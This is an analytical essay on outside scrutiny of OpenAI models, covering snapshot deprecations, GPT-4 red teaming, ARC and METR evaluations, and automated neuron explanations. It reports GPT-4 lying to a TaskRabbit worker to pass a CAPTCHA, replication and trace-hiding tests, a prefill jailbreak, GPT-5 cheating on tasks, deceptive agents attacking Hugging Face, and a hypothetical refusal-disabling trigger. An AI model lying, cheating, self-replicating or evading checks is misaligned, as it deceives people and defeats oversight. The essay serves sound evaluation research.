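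The study also could not settle the rumour that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not claiming this. They had compared only two snapshots, while many complaints came from people using ChatGPT, which OpenAI could change at other times. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an attempt to track such changes by collecting ChatGPT's answers to 21 sets of test questions, some of them every day. The project could record when the answers changed but did not investigate why.

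### Codex and the retirement of models

Dated snapshots protect researchers from unannounced changes only while the company keeps them running. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, its earlier model for writing programs, by that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and noted that the search probably missed some.

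OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, this was supposed to improve their programming results. But a better model doesn't help researchers check an old experiment. If they repeat it on a different model and get a different result, they can't tell whether the first paper was wrong or the models differ.

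After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex for a limited time and decided who qualified. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives two shutdown dates for the main version of Codex, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so some people probably kept access until the later date.

OpenAI originally planned to retire the March snapshot of GPT-4 in September 2023, three months after its replacement came out. In the note of 20 July, it postponed the retirement until at least June 2024, citing customer feedback. The snapshot stayed available for three years, much longer than researchers had feared.

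### Repeating the 2023 studies in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, neither of the GPT-4 snapshots in the study was available through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI lists these dates:

| Snapshots | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March and June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-4 for longer texts, March and June 2023 | 6 June 2025 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |

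The last date comes from a notice that OpenAI sent to developers in April 2026. OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. By 18 November OpenAI no longer listed gpt-4-0613 among upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it retired the model on schedule. The GPT-4 Turbo models from late 2023 and 2024 had the same two shutdown dates in 2026.

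OpenAI says customers can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, under a separate retirement policy. In 2025 it promised to keep each version available for at least 12 months, plus six more for existing customers, which would not have kept a 2023 model available until late 2026.

Ordinary researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison between March and June. Nor can they repeat the two large studies of Codeforces problems, since one used gpt-4-0314 and the other gpt-4-0613. OpenAI may still have the weights for both snapshots. If so, it could make the experiments repeatable by giving researchers access.

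Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, so anyone can recount the correct answers or apply a different marking rule. But nobody can tell from the saved answers whether a differently worded prompt would have got the June version to count happy numbers correctly.

By 2026, OpenAI had become more open about updates. Its *Changelog* records that on 25 September the company fixed a fault that had made two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. A similar note in June 2023 would have prevented some of the argument over GPT-4.

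OpenAI also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave only three months' notice for the remaining versions of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.1. OpenAI does not let users change this setting on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so researchers may need to ask each question more times to separate a real change from chance.

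Models can also still change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

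## What outside testers of GPT-4 were allowed to see

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 to look for dangers while it could still change the model. They worked on unfinished versions, and OpenAI decided which ones they saw and how much it told them. Martínez, Chen and the others who checked GPT-4 in 2023 used the released model, as any paying customer could.

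### The experts and the versions they tested

The experts did red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it looked for people with earlier research or experience in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, healthcare and several other fields. It admitted that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also said the selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. OpenAI had designed and tested most of its safeguards in English, so both the company and its testers could easily have missed a fault that appeared only in Bengali.

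The experts used GPT-4-early, which had little safety training, and later versions whose safeguards OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI called these later versions precursors to GPT-4-launch, the version it released. The only adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch that OpenAI described was internal and took place on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

OpenAI used the experts' findings to decide which automatic tests to build and to judge which safeguards worked. It also added some of the experts' prompts to the data used to train the model to refuse. This probably made GPT-4 safer, but those prompts were then no longer good tests, so each new version needed new ones. OpenAI ran several rounds of red teaming as it added safeguards.

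Some experts got risky help from GPT-4. In research on weapons, they found that it sometimes saved several hours compared with ordinary search engines, with no loss of accuracy. One expert connected an early version to software for searching scientific papers and chemical catalogues, and it found purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug. Other experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. Those who tested hacking found that it could explain some weaknesses in a program, but only if the code fitted into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

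### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that ran in a loop:

1. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and some code.
2. The program ran the code and gave GPT-4 the result.
3. GPT-4 used the result to choose its next step, and could delegate work to copies of itself.

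ARC then investigated whether such a system, given a rented computer to run on and a little cash, could make money and set up copies of itself. The system's tasks included tricking a particular person with a fake message, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one. It acknowledged that the final version had a longer context window and sometimes solved problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. The longer window may also have eased the limit that the hacking experts encountered. ARC could not fine-tune the versions it received, and OpenAI did not say how long ARC had them.

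In preliminary experiments, ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI added that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of the released model's risky abilities was possible.

The system card's overview is less careful. OpenAI also called the evaluation preliminary there, but concluded that "the current model is probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so". Someone who read only the overview would probably think this applied to the GPT-4 they could use, which ARC had never tested.

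According to the website of METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation team, ARC published an update on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. OpenAI had published its summary of the work three days earlier.

### What success and failure on a test can prove

In one of ARC's tests, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

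That one conversation shows that the version ARC tested could tell a useful lie to a stranger. ARC's limited access does not weaken this finding, because more access would not have changed what the model said in that conversation. The released version might have refused to lie in the same situation, but safety training had probably not removed the ability.

ARC's failure to get GPT-4 to replicate itself is much weaker evidence about the released model than about the versions ARC tested. To conclude that the released model could not replicate itself, we would have to assume that it was no more capable than those versions and that nobody else would get it to do more than ARC had. OpenAI's description contradicts the first assumption, and its remark about fine-tuning casts doubt on the second.

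A fairly small improvement between versions could have changed the result, because replication takes many steps. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it takes 20 steps and a mistake at any one ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its attempts, and would fail five times in a row about half the time. A later version that got each step right 97% of the time would succeed in about 54% of attempts. A tester who sees an early version fail therefore cannot assume that the next version will also fail.

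Fine-tuning might have brought out an ability that GPT-4 did not show in ARC's tests. OpenAI's customers could not fine-tune GPT-4 in March 2023 either, so ARC tested the model roughly as people would use it. That was a fair defence of the test at the time, although it would not have applied to someone who stole the weights. It became weaker in November 2023, when OpenAI began to let selected customers fine-tune GPT-4. The system card had explicitly excluded custom fine-tuning.

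OpenAI could have removed both of these limits on ARC's work. Lack of time may partly explain why ARC didn't get the final version, since OpenAI was still testing it four days before the release. Giving ARC a month with it would probably have delayed the release by a month. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race between AI developers, which was one reason to accept a delay.

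Even with the final model and permission to fine-tune it, ARC could not have proved that GPT-4 was unable to replicate itself, because the network is inherently opaque. But if GPT-4 had failed to replicate itself under those conditions, that would have been much better evidence than the failure OpenAI reported.

### Nathan Labenz's account

OpenAI thanked 41 of its expert testers by name. They included Noam Kolt, who later co-wrote the paper arguing that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and Nathan Labenz, who worked at Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI. Labenz described his experience on a podcast, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. His account is one participant's testimony, given a year after the events. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he recorded it on 21 November 2023, four days after OpenAI's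 board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he hoped it would help explain the board's decision.

Labenz said he had tested GPT-4 almost full-time for two months in 2022 and had seen three or four versions. The first did whatever he asked. OpenAI then supplied a "Safety Edition" and told testers to expect it to refuse all unsafe requests. It refused when he asked plainly how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when he started its reply with a few agreeable words. He said OpenAI's staff could not reproduce this at first, so he sent them screenshots.

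Labenz found the programme small and the other testers not very engaged. One of them reported that the new model was no better than GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to poor prompting. If he was right, even an outside expert in chemistry or law could report a failure because they lacked skill with language models.

OpenAI also told testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Labenz partly got around this by typing in individual questions. That gave him a rough idea of how GPT-4 compared with published models, but not a full set of scores that other people could check.

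OpenAI's secrecy about its plans bothered him most. He wanted to know whether there was a timetable for the release, how well the company had to control the model before releasing it, and whether it had a plan for controlling the next one. He said he had not asked for the parameter count or the training methods. OpenAI's staff politely declined to tell him about the plans, so he could report that a safeguard had failed but could not judge whether OpenAI would delay the release because of it.

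Labenz consulted a few people he trusted outside OpenAI, and they put him in touch with a member of its board. Labenz said the board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme for talking to others about the model. He believed that another tester had reported him out of fear that news of such a powerful system would speed up the race to build more.

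This account of OpenAI's replies comes from Labenz, who was fairly generous to the company. The staff told him that he had seen an early stage of the work and that more safeguards were coming. When ChatGPT came out that November, he tried his old prompts and found it far harder to break than the Safety Edition. He later told OpenAI that it should tell its testers more, and he said the company agreed that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently. By the time he spoke publicly, he thought OpenAI was much more serious about safety than he had feared.

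The system card supports part of Labenz's story. In it, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4-early would produce dangerous content and conceded that even GPT-4-launch remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The card does not mention his removal or his talk with the board member, and Labenz admitted that repeated recall might have distorted his memory of that conversation.

### What METR has seen since

METR has since evaluated several of OpenAI's newer models, and OpenAI has let it see more than ARC saw in 2023. The table also includes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

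| Work | Access to the model | Other material | Conditions on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC on GPT-4, published 2023 | Several early versions, without fine-tuning | None that OpenAI mentioned | None that OpenAI mentioned |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | The version that reasons before it answers | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Some redactions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final version and a "railfree" version | Raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's approval of the text |
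| METR and Redwood on the agents, August 2026 | None to the main model involved | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and talks with staff | OpenAI could redact |

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had made the evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than those of earlier models. This was partly because METR could check whether the model was failing tests on purpose. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that deliberate failure was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In the same review, METR also found that the model had cheated many times.

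This access partly replaces what ARC had in 2023 without asking, when GPT-4 would write its reasoning as ordinary text if a user told it to think out loud. Newer models reason before they answer, and OpenAI does not normally show customers the raw text of that reasoning. Reading it helps an evaluator, but the network itself remains opaque.

OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its results on GPT-5 were not misleading. An evaluator who relies on a model's reasoning needs to know, for instance, whether the developer trained that reasoning to look harmless. Only the developer can tell the evaluator this, unless it opens its training records. Through the checklist, METR got information that ARC probably never had, but it still had to trust OpenAI that the information was accurate.

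METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided one of the main weaknesses of ARC's test. The "railfree" version presumably lacked some of the usual safety restrictions, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include fine-tuning, weights or activations.

The August 2026 investigation was different because it examined something that had already happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could read what the agents had done and written, but they could not rerun the main model under changed conditions to find out why. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

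OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on what to leave out. The work covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, mostly from 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how good the company's own investigation was. He and his colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report on the incident before it was published.

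The three investigators had the transcripts but could not read them all, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for much of the analysis. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. Readers quoted the details in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In one case, the AI's write-up did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed this and found no sign that the AI had understated it on purpose. OpenAI had withheld nothing in that case, and the agents' writing was mostly readable, but there was too much of it to read in the time available.

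### Who decides what evaluators can publish

METR said that OpenAI required approval of METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Deeper access can therefore come with less freedom to publish. A company has much more reason to check the work of a tester who has read its model's raw reasoning than the work of one who has seen only what customers see.

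Evaluators can reduce the problem by disclosing what kind of material is missing. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of them had affected the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues similarly said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. A reader who accepts these assurances is trusting METR and Redwood. That is better than trusting OpenAI about its own model, but the reader still cannot check the missing material.

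One reader in the online discussion argued that nobody should call the August report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people back. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and accepts free use of their models. For this investigation, that use would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises and twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient.

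The report contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, even though the company had the power to redact it. But OpenAI also chose the period and agreed on the list of questions in advance, and those limits leave no redactions for readers to notice.

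## OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2

The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI gave it prompts and read its replies. In a May 2023 study, OpenAI instead tried to explain a model's internal workings, using GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 XL's weights were already public, and OpenAI also released the explanations, their scores and its code. Outsiders could therefore check this work much more thoroughly than OpenAI's claims about GPT-4. Because secrecy was only a small obstacle, the study also shows roughly how hard it was in 2023 to explain a network even with full access to it.

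### Explaining, simulating and scoring

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, arranged in 48 layers of 6,400 each. A researcher can study a neuron by reading passages that activate it and looking for what they have in common. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to study the whole model, so OpenAI used GPT-4 instead.

The team first ran text through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later reused OpenAI's code, the text was 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long. The team then did the following for every neuron:

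1. They gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list with one token per line and the activation beside it. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation of what the neuron responded to.
2. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and some other excerpts without the activations. GPT-4 predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token.
3. They compared the predictions with the real activations and computed a score.

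The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from the fifth layer. GPT-4 described neuron 131 as responding to citations, and the neuron did activate on a chapter-and-verse reference to the Testament of Moses, an ancient religious text.

The score is the correlation between the real activations r and the predicted activations p, where r̄ and p̄ are their averages:

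score = Σ(r − r̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(r − r̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose GPT-4's explanation of a neuron is "legal words", and the test sentence is this one:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| guilty | 0 | 2 |
| lawyer | 10 | 8 |
| left | 0 | 0 |
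| court | 5 | 4 |

The averages are 3 and 2.8, and the formula gives 58 / √(80 × 44.8), or about 0.97. GPT-4 was slightly wrong about three words, but it got the pattern right. Halving all its predictions would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

We can add a sixth word, "whistling", on which the neuron activates at 9 because it also responds to musical sounds. Nothing in the explanation suggests this, so GPT-4 predicts 0. The score falls to about 0.59, although the explanation is as good for legal words as before.

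A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If a neuron responds to both legal words and musical sounds, an explanation that mentions both might still score well, but a neuron with twenty unrelated triggers has no short explanation. Some triggers may also be missing from the excerpts GPT-4 is given, which total 320 tokens out of about 3.8 million. If legal words produce the five highest activations, the excerpts may not mention music.

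### How well the explanations scored

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, and described most of them as not very interesting. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Even the best-explained neurons could therefore have much unexplained behaviour.

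The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Scores generally fell in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues got an average of 0.12 using OpenAI's original prompt on 480 neurons chosen at random from all layers.

Lee and colleagues' scores aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because they used a version of GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for the second step, making the predictions. That step used the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, which OpenAI's API did not provide for GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 therefore affected what others could repeat, even though the network being studied was fully public.

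OpenAI also paid people to write explanations. These scored higher than GPT-4's but were still poor, so GPT-4's lack of skill was only part of the reason for its low scores.

A simpler comparison used a lookup table, which lists the neuron's average activation on each token and ignores the surrounding words. Some neurons depend on those words. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, describe one from OpenAI's study that responds to "had" only in sentences about how things could have been different, and another that responds to "together" only after "get". If a tenth of all uses of "had" are in such sentences and the neuron's activation on them is 10, the table will predict 1 for every "had". A good explanation should predict such a neuron's activations better than the table does. OpenAI used such comparisons to find neurons that did more than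 recognise single words.

Several changes raised the scores. One was having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its explanation and revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Using more capable models to write the explanations also helped, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Training the explained model with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its activation, raised scores as well.

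By contrast, scores fell sharply as the explained model grew, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. This made the method less promising for explaining GPT-4 itself.

OpenAI also tried explaining directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, in case a concept was spread across many of them. It started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the weights to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions it found had an average score of 0.718, nearly five times the average for single neurons. The comparison favors the directions because OpenAI had adjusted them to raise the score. But the results did show that short phrases could describe some patterns in the layer, even though they could not describe most of its individual neurons.

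### Replacing a neuron's activations

A neuron affects what a model writes only through its effect on the rest of the network, which correlation doesn't measure. OpenAI therefore also tested some explanations by changing the neurons' activations while GPT-2 was running. This technique is related to ablation, which means disabling part of a network.

The team disabled a neuron by replacing all its activations with their average. A constant value tells the rest of the network nothing about the text. In a separate run, they replaced the activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from the explanation. Each time they measured how much GPT-2's probabilities for the next token changed, using a quantity that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The score was:

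ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

For example, if disabling the neuron changes the output by 0.010 and substituting the predicted activations changes it by 0.002, the score is 0.8, and the explanation captures most of what the neuron contributes. If substituting the predicted activations changes the output by 0.0098, the score is 0.02, and using the explanation is hardly better than disabling the neuron.

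This test took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that most explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text. It also reports similar results for an image classification network, where earlier explanation methods averaged at most 0.02 and the paper's own method reached 0.07.

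In the image network, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation. If the score equalled the square in GPT-2, a neuron with a correlation of 0.15 would have an ablation score of about 0.02. Nobody could then use a typical explanation to predict the neuron's effect on the model's output.

### OpenAI's stated limits and its larger aim

OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses. It noted that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for, in which case even a perfect explainer could not describe it in a short phrase.

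GPT-4's explanations also covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. For instance, two neurons might both respond to full stops, while one helps the model start the next word with a capital letter and the other helps it count sentences. GPT-4 would give them the same explanation, which could score highly for both.

OpenAI also did not try to explain the mechanism that makes a neuron activate, so it warned that a good explanation might describe only a correlation. A neuron that activates on "court" in news stories might be responding to the legal meaning or just to the word itself. Both explanations predict the same activations until someone tests the neuron on text that uses the word in another sense, such as an article about tennis.

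Cost was another limit. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, or roughly 13 cents each. (Features are patterns of activation that researchers extract with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, and explain in place of neurons.)

OpenAI pursued the approach because it wanted to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Human researchers were not going to examine billions of neurons, but AI models might, and they would write better explanations as they improved. The company wanted to eventually interpret its largest models to find safety problems before and after release. It said it had a long way to go before it could detect something like dishonesty.

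The plan depends on explainers improving faster than the models they explain become harder to understand. OpenAI's results were discouraging, since scores rose slowly with better explainers but fell a lot when the model being explained was larger. But OpenAI had tested only one simple method, and its results for directions suggested that choosing better units to explain could help more than using a better explainer.

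### An outside test of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (September 2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University, checked the explanations that OpenAI had rated most highly. They picked 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

#### Whether the neurons responded as described

The first test, which they called the observational mode, treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. An explanation can fail in two ways:

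- The neuron doesn't activate on something that fits. To look for these errors, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences.
- The neuron activates on something that doesn't fit. To find these, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages matched the explanation.

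The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. They left out the wrong or ambiguous ones.

The neurons activated on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). The harmonic mean of these figures, the F1 score, was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect and randomly paired explanations got 0. The explanations clearly contained some information, but they were often wrong. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to days of the week activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping.

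This test was stricter than OpenAI's because the team counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that its best explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A weak response to an unrelated word therefore counted fully against an explanation. The stricter test might account for some of the low recall, but not for a supposed days-of-the-week neuron failing to respond to Thursday.

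Huang and colleagues also showed how a poor explanation can get a perfect score from OpenAI's method. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed the score from ten excerpts, the five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the explanation works on them. It fails only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of detecting the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

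Across the 300 explanations, OpenAI's scores had a correlation of −0.1 with results on the new test. All 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a relationship harder to see, but a user who picked the highest-scoring ones would have gotten no better results.

#### Whether the neurons affected what GPT-2 wrote

The second test, the intervention mode, checked whether GPT-2 used the neurons in the way their explanations suggested. The researchers looked for simple tasks that GPT-2 always got right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then ran GPT-2 on "The year after 2000 is" and copied a neuron's activation from that run into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, GPT-2 should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

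They ran tests like this on numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. Since one neuron might have too little effect to matter, they swapped groups of neurons. They chose the groups by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by measuring which neurons were most active on the relevant words and least active on others.

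Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random on every task except those involving numbers, and even there the third method worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by the third method could account for 80% of the causal effect. GPT-2's neurons carried the information, and a simple calculation could find many of the important ones, but GPT-4's explanations did not lead people to them.

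The researchers never found a task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. This counts against using explanations of single neurons to predict or control a model. An engineer who used them to change how GPT-2 handles verbs would have done about as well by editing neurons at random. The result doesn't prove that single neurons do nothing, because several may carry the same information, and a different task might have revealed an effect.

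Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language was a good medium for explanations. One of GPT-4's explanations was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". Such vague explanations are hard to prove wrong. The researchers suggested a more exact medium, such as a programming language, although fewer people could read it.

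OpenAI published a claim about GPT-2's neurons, and outside researchers could test it because they had the model's weights. They showed that the claim was weaker than it looked, and thanked two of the original researchers for discussing the test with them. No one outside OpenAI could have tested a claim about GPT-4's neurons in this way, because that model's weights are not public.

### One opaque model explaining another

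One objection to the method is that GPT-4 is itself a network nobody can explain. If people cannot trust GPT-2's workings, they have even less reason to trust explanations of them generated by a larger and more secret model. A commenter in the online discussion *New OpenAI Paper* objected that using a larger model to understand a model "does not look safe".

The main reply is that nobody has to trust GPT-4's reasoning, because the score compares its predictions with GPT-2's real activations. A scientist can test a hypothesis without knowing how someone came up with it. If GPT-4 makes up an explanation, its predictions will probably be wrong and score poorly. OpenAI knew from these scores that most of the explanations were bad.

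The reply is correct but incomplete, because GPT-4 also made the predictions. In principle, the model that writes an explanation and the model that reads it could share a code that means nothing to people, so a strange phrase could score well without explaining anything. OpenAI's team considered this possibility and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, checked whether people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. People did, which makes a hidden code unlikely. GPT-4 may also have given some good explanations low scores, because it was worse than people at predicting activations from an explanation.

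Human approval also has limits. In Lee and colleagues' study, five team members rated explanations of fairly well-explained neurons and gave those GPT-4 wrote with OpenAI's original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. In the team's own scoring, GPT-4's explanations of neurons like these had an average correlation of only 0.23. This may be partly because a weaker model made the predictions. But people may also like an explanation that fits the examples they see without noticing that it would fail on others.

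The comparison with real activations also covers only the text in the test, a limitation that matters most for safety. Suppose a neuron responds to legal words and also to a secret phrase that switches off the model's refusals, and the phrase appears in one excerpt in a million. There is about a 94% chance that none of the 60,000 excerpts contains it. GPT-4 could then write an honest explanation that gets a high score but doesn't mention the phrase.

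The commenters also argued about whether the explainer always has to be more capable than the model it explains. One thought it did not, because each layer of a large network does something fairly simple to the output of the layer before, so someone who understands the earlier layers can understand the next. Another expected larger models to use more sophisticated methods that would take more intelligence to follow.

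OpenAI's results don't settle this, because its method explained every neuron directly in terms of the original text instead of working layer by layer. It did this even for neurons in layer 48, which depend on everything the first 47 layers have computed. The fall in scores for larger models may therefore reflect a poor way of dividing up the problem.

### Cheaper explanations, experiments and agents

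Researchers soon made the method cheaper, which left cost a much smaller obstacle than accuracy. The original prompt for GPT-4 averaged 2,338 tokens, partly because it listed an activation for every token. Lee and colleagues replaced this with ordinary text followed by a list of the words that activated the neuron most, cutting the average to 959 tokens. The new prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 but made no real difference to GPT-4's. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that its process could explain 1.5 million features for $1,300 with an open model, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

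Others tested explainers on artificial problems with known answers, which real neurons don't have. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that recovered the correct description 88% of the time, and about 67% when researchers added noise or restricted the text it could use. These results may be too optimistic, because the researchers took the text from the same dataset as the answers.

Many later researchers explain features rather than neurons, but they still use OpenAI's basic method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five ways of scoring explanations that use less compute than OpenAI's. One scores an explanation by how the output changes when researchers alter the feature, and it explained some features that the other methods had missed. It addresses the limitation of OpenAI's method regarding downstream effects, but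 only for the effects that researchers test.

OpenAI's method was still in use in 2025. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used the method's score to measure how easy a new kind of network was to interpret, but the researchers had the money and time to score only one of their models. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers the method for newer models such as Google's Gemma. In May 2025 the site added a version, described on its *np_token-act-pair-logits* page, that also shows the explainer which output words the neuron or feature makes more likely. The prompt includes an instruction to leave out expressions like "phrases related to", which are vague in the way Huang and colleagues had complained about.

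Several papers in 2026 let the explainer do experiments. In one of them, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, researchers changed a feature inside a model that handles pictures and text, and used the model's own words to describe the feature. Combining this with the pictures that activated the feature most gave better explanations on four measures, and larger language models did better.

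Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, went further with a system that proposes several competing explanations, writes prompts to tell them apart, and revises the explanations based on the results. For a neuron that seems to respond to years, such a system could try "2001" directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random excerpt. The researchers report better explanations than a single attempt produces, and the system keeps a record of its tests that a person can check. They worked on Gemma-2 models and on specially trained networks in which most weights are zero, which are probably easier to explain than a network like GPT-4.

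In November 2026, Willison (2026) described a paper in which Takehi and colleagues gave language models the raw weights of another model as text, without any activations. They found that GPT-6 Astra could interpret and modify the weights. Willison got one of their examples to work with a much smaller model on his laptop. Reading weights could in principle reveal the mechanism that OpenAI's explanations left out, but the model being read has to be tiny, since GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights would take billions of tokens to write down.

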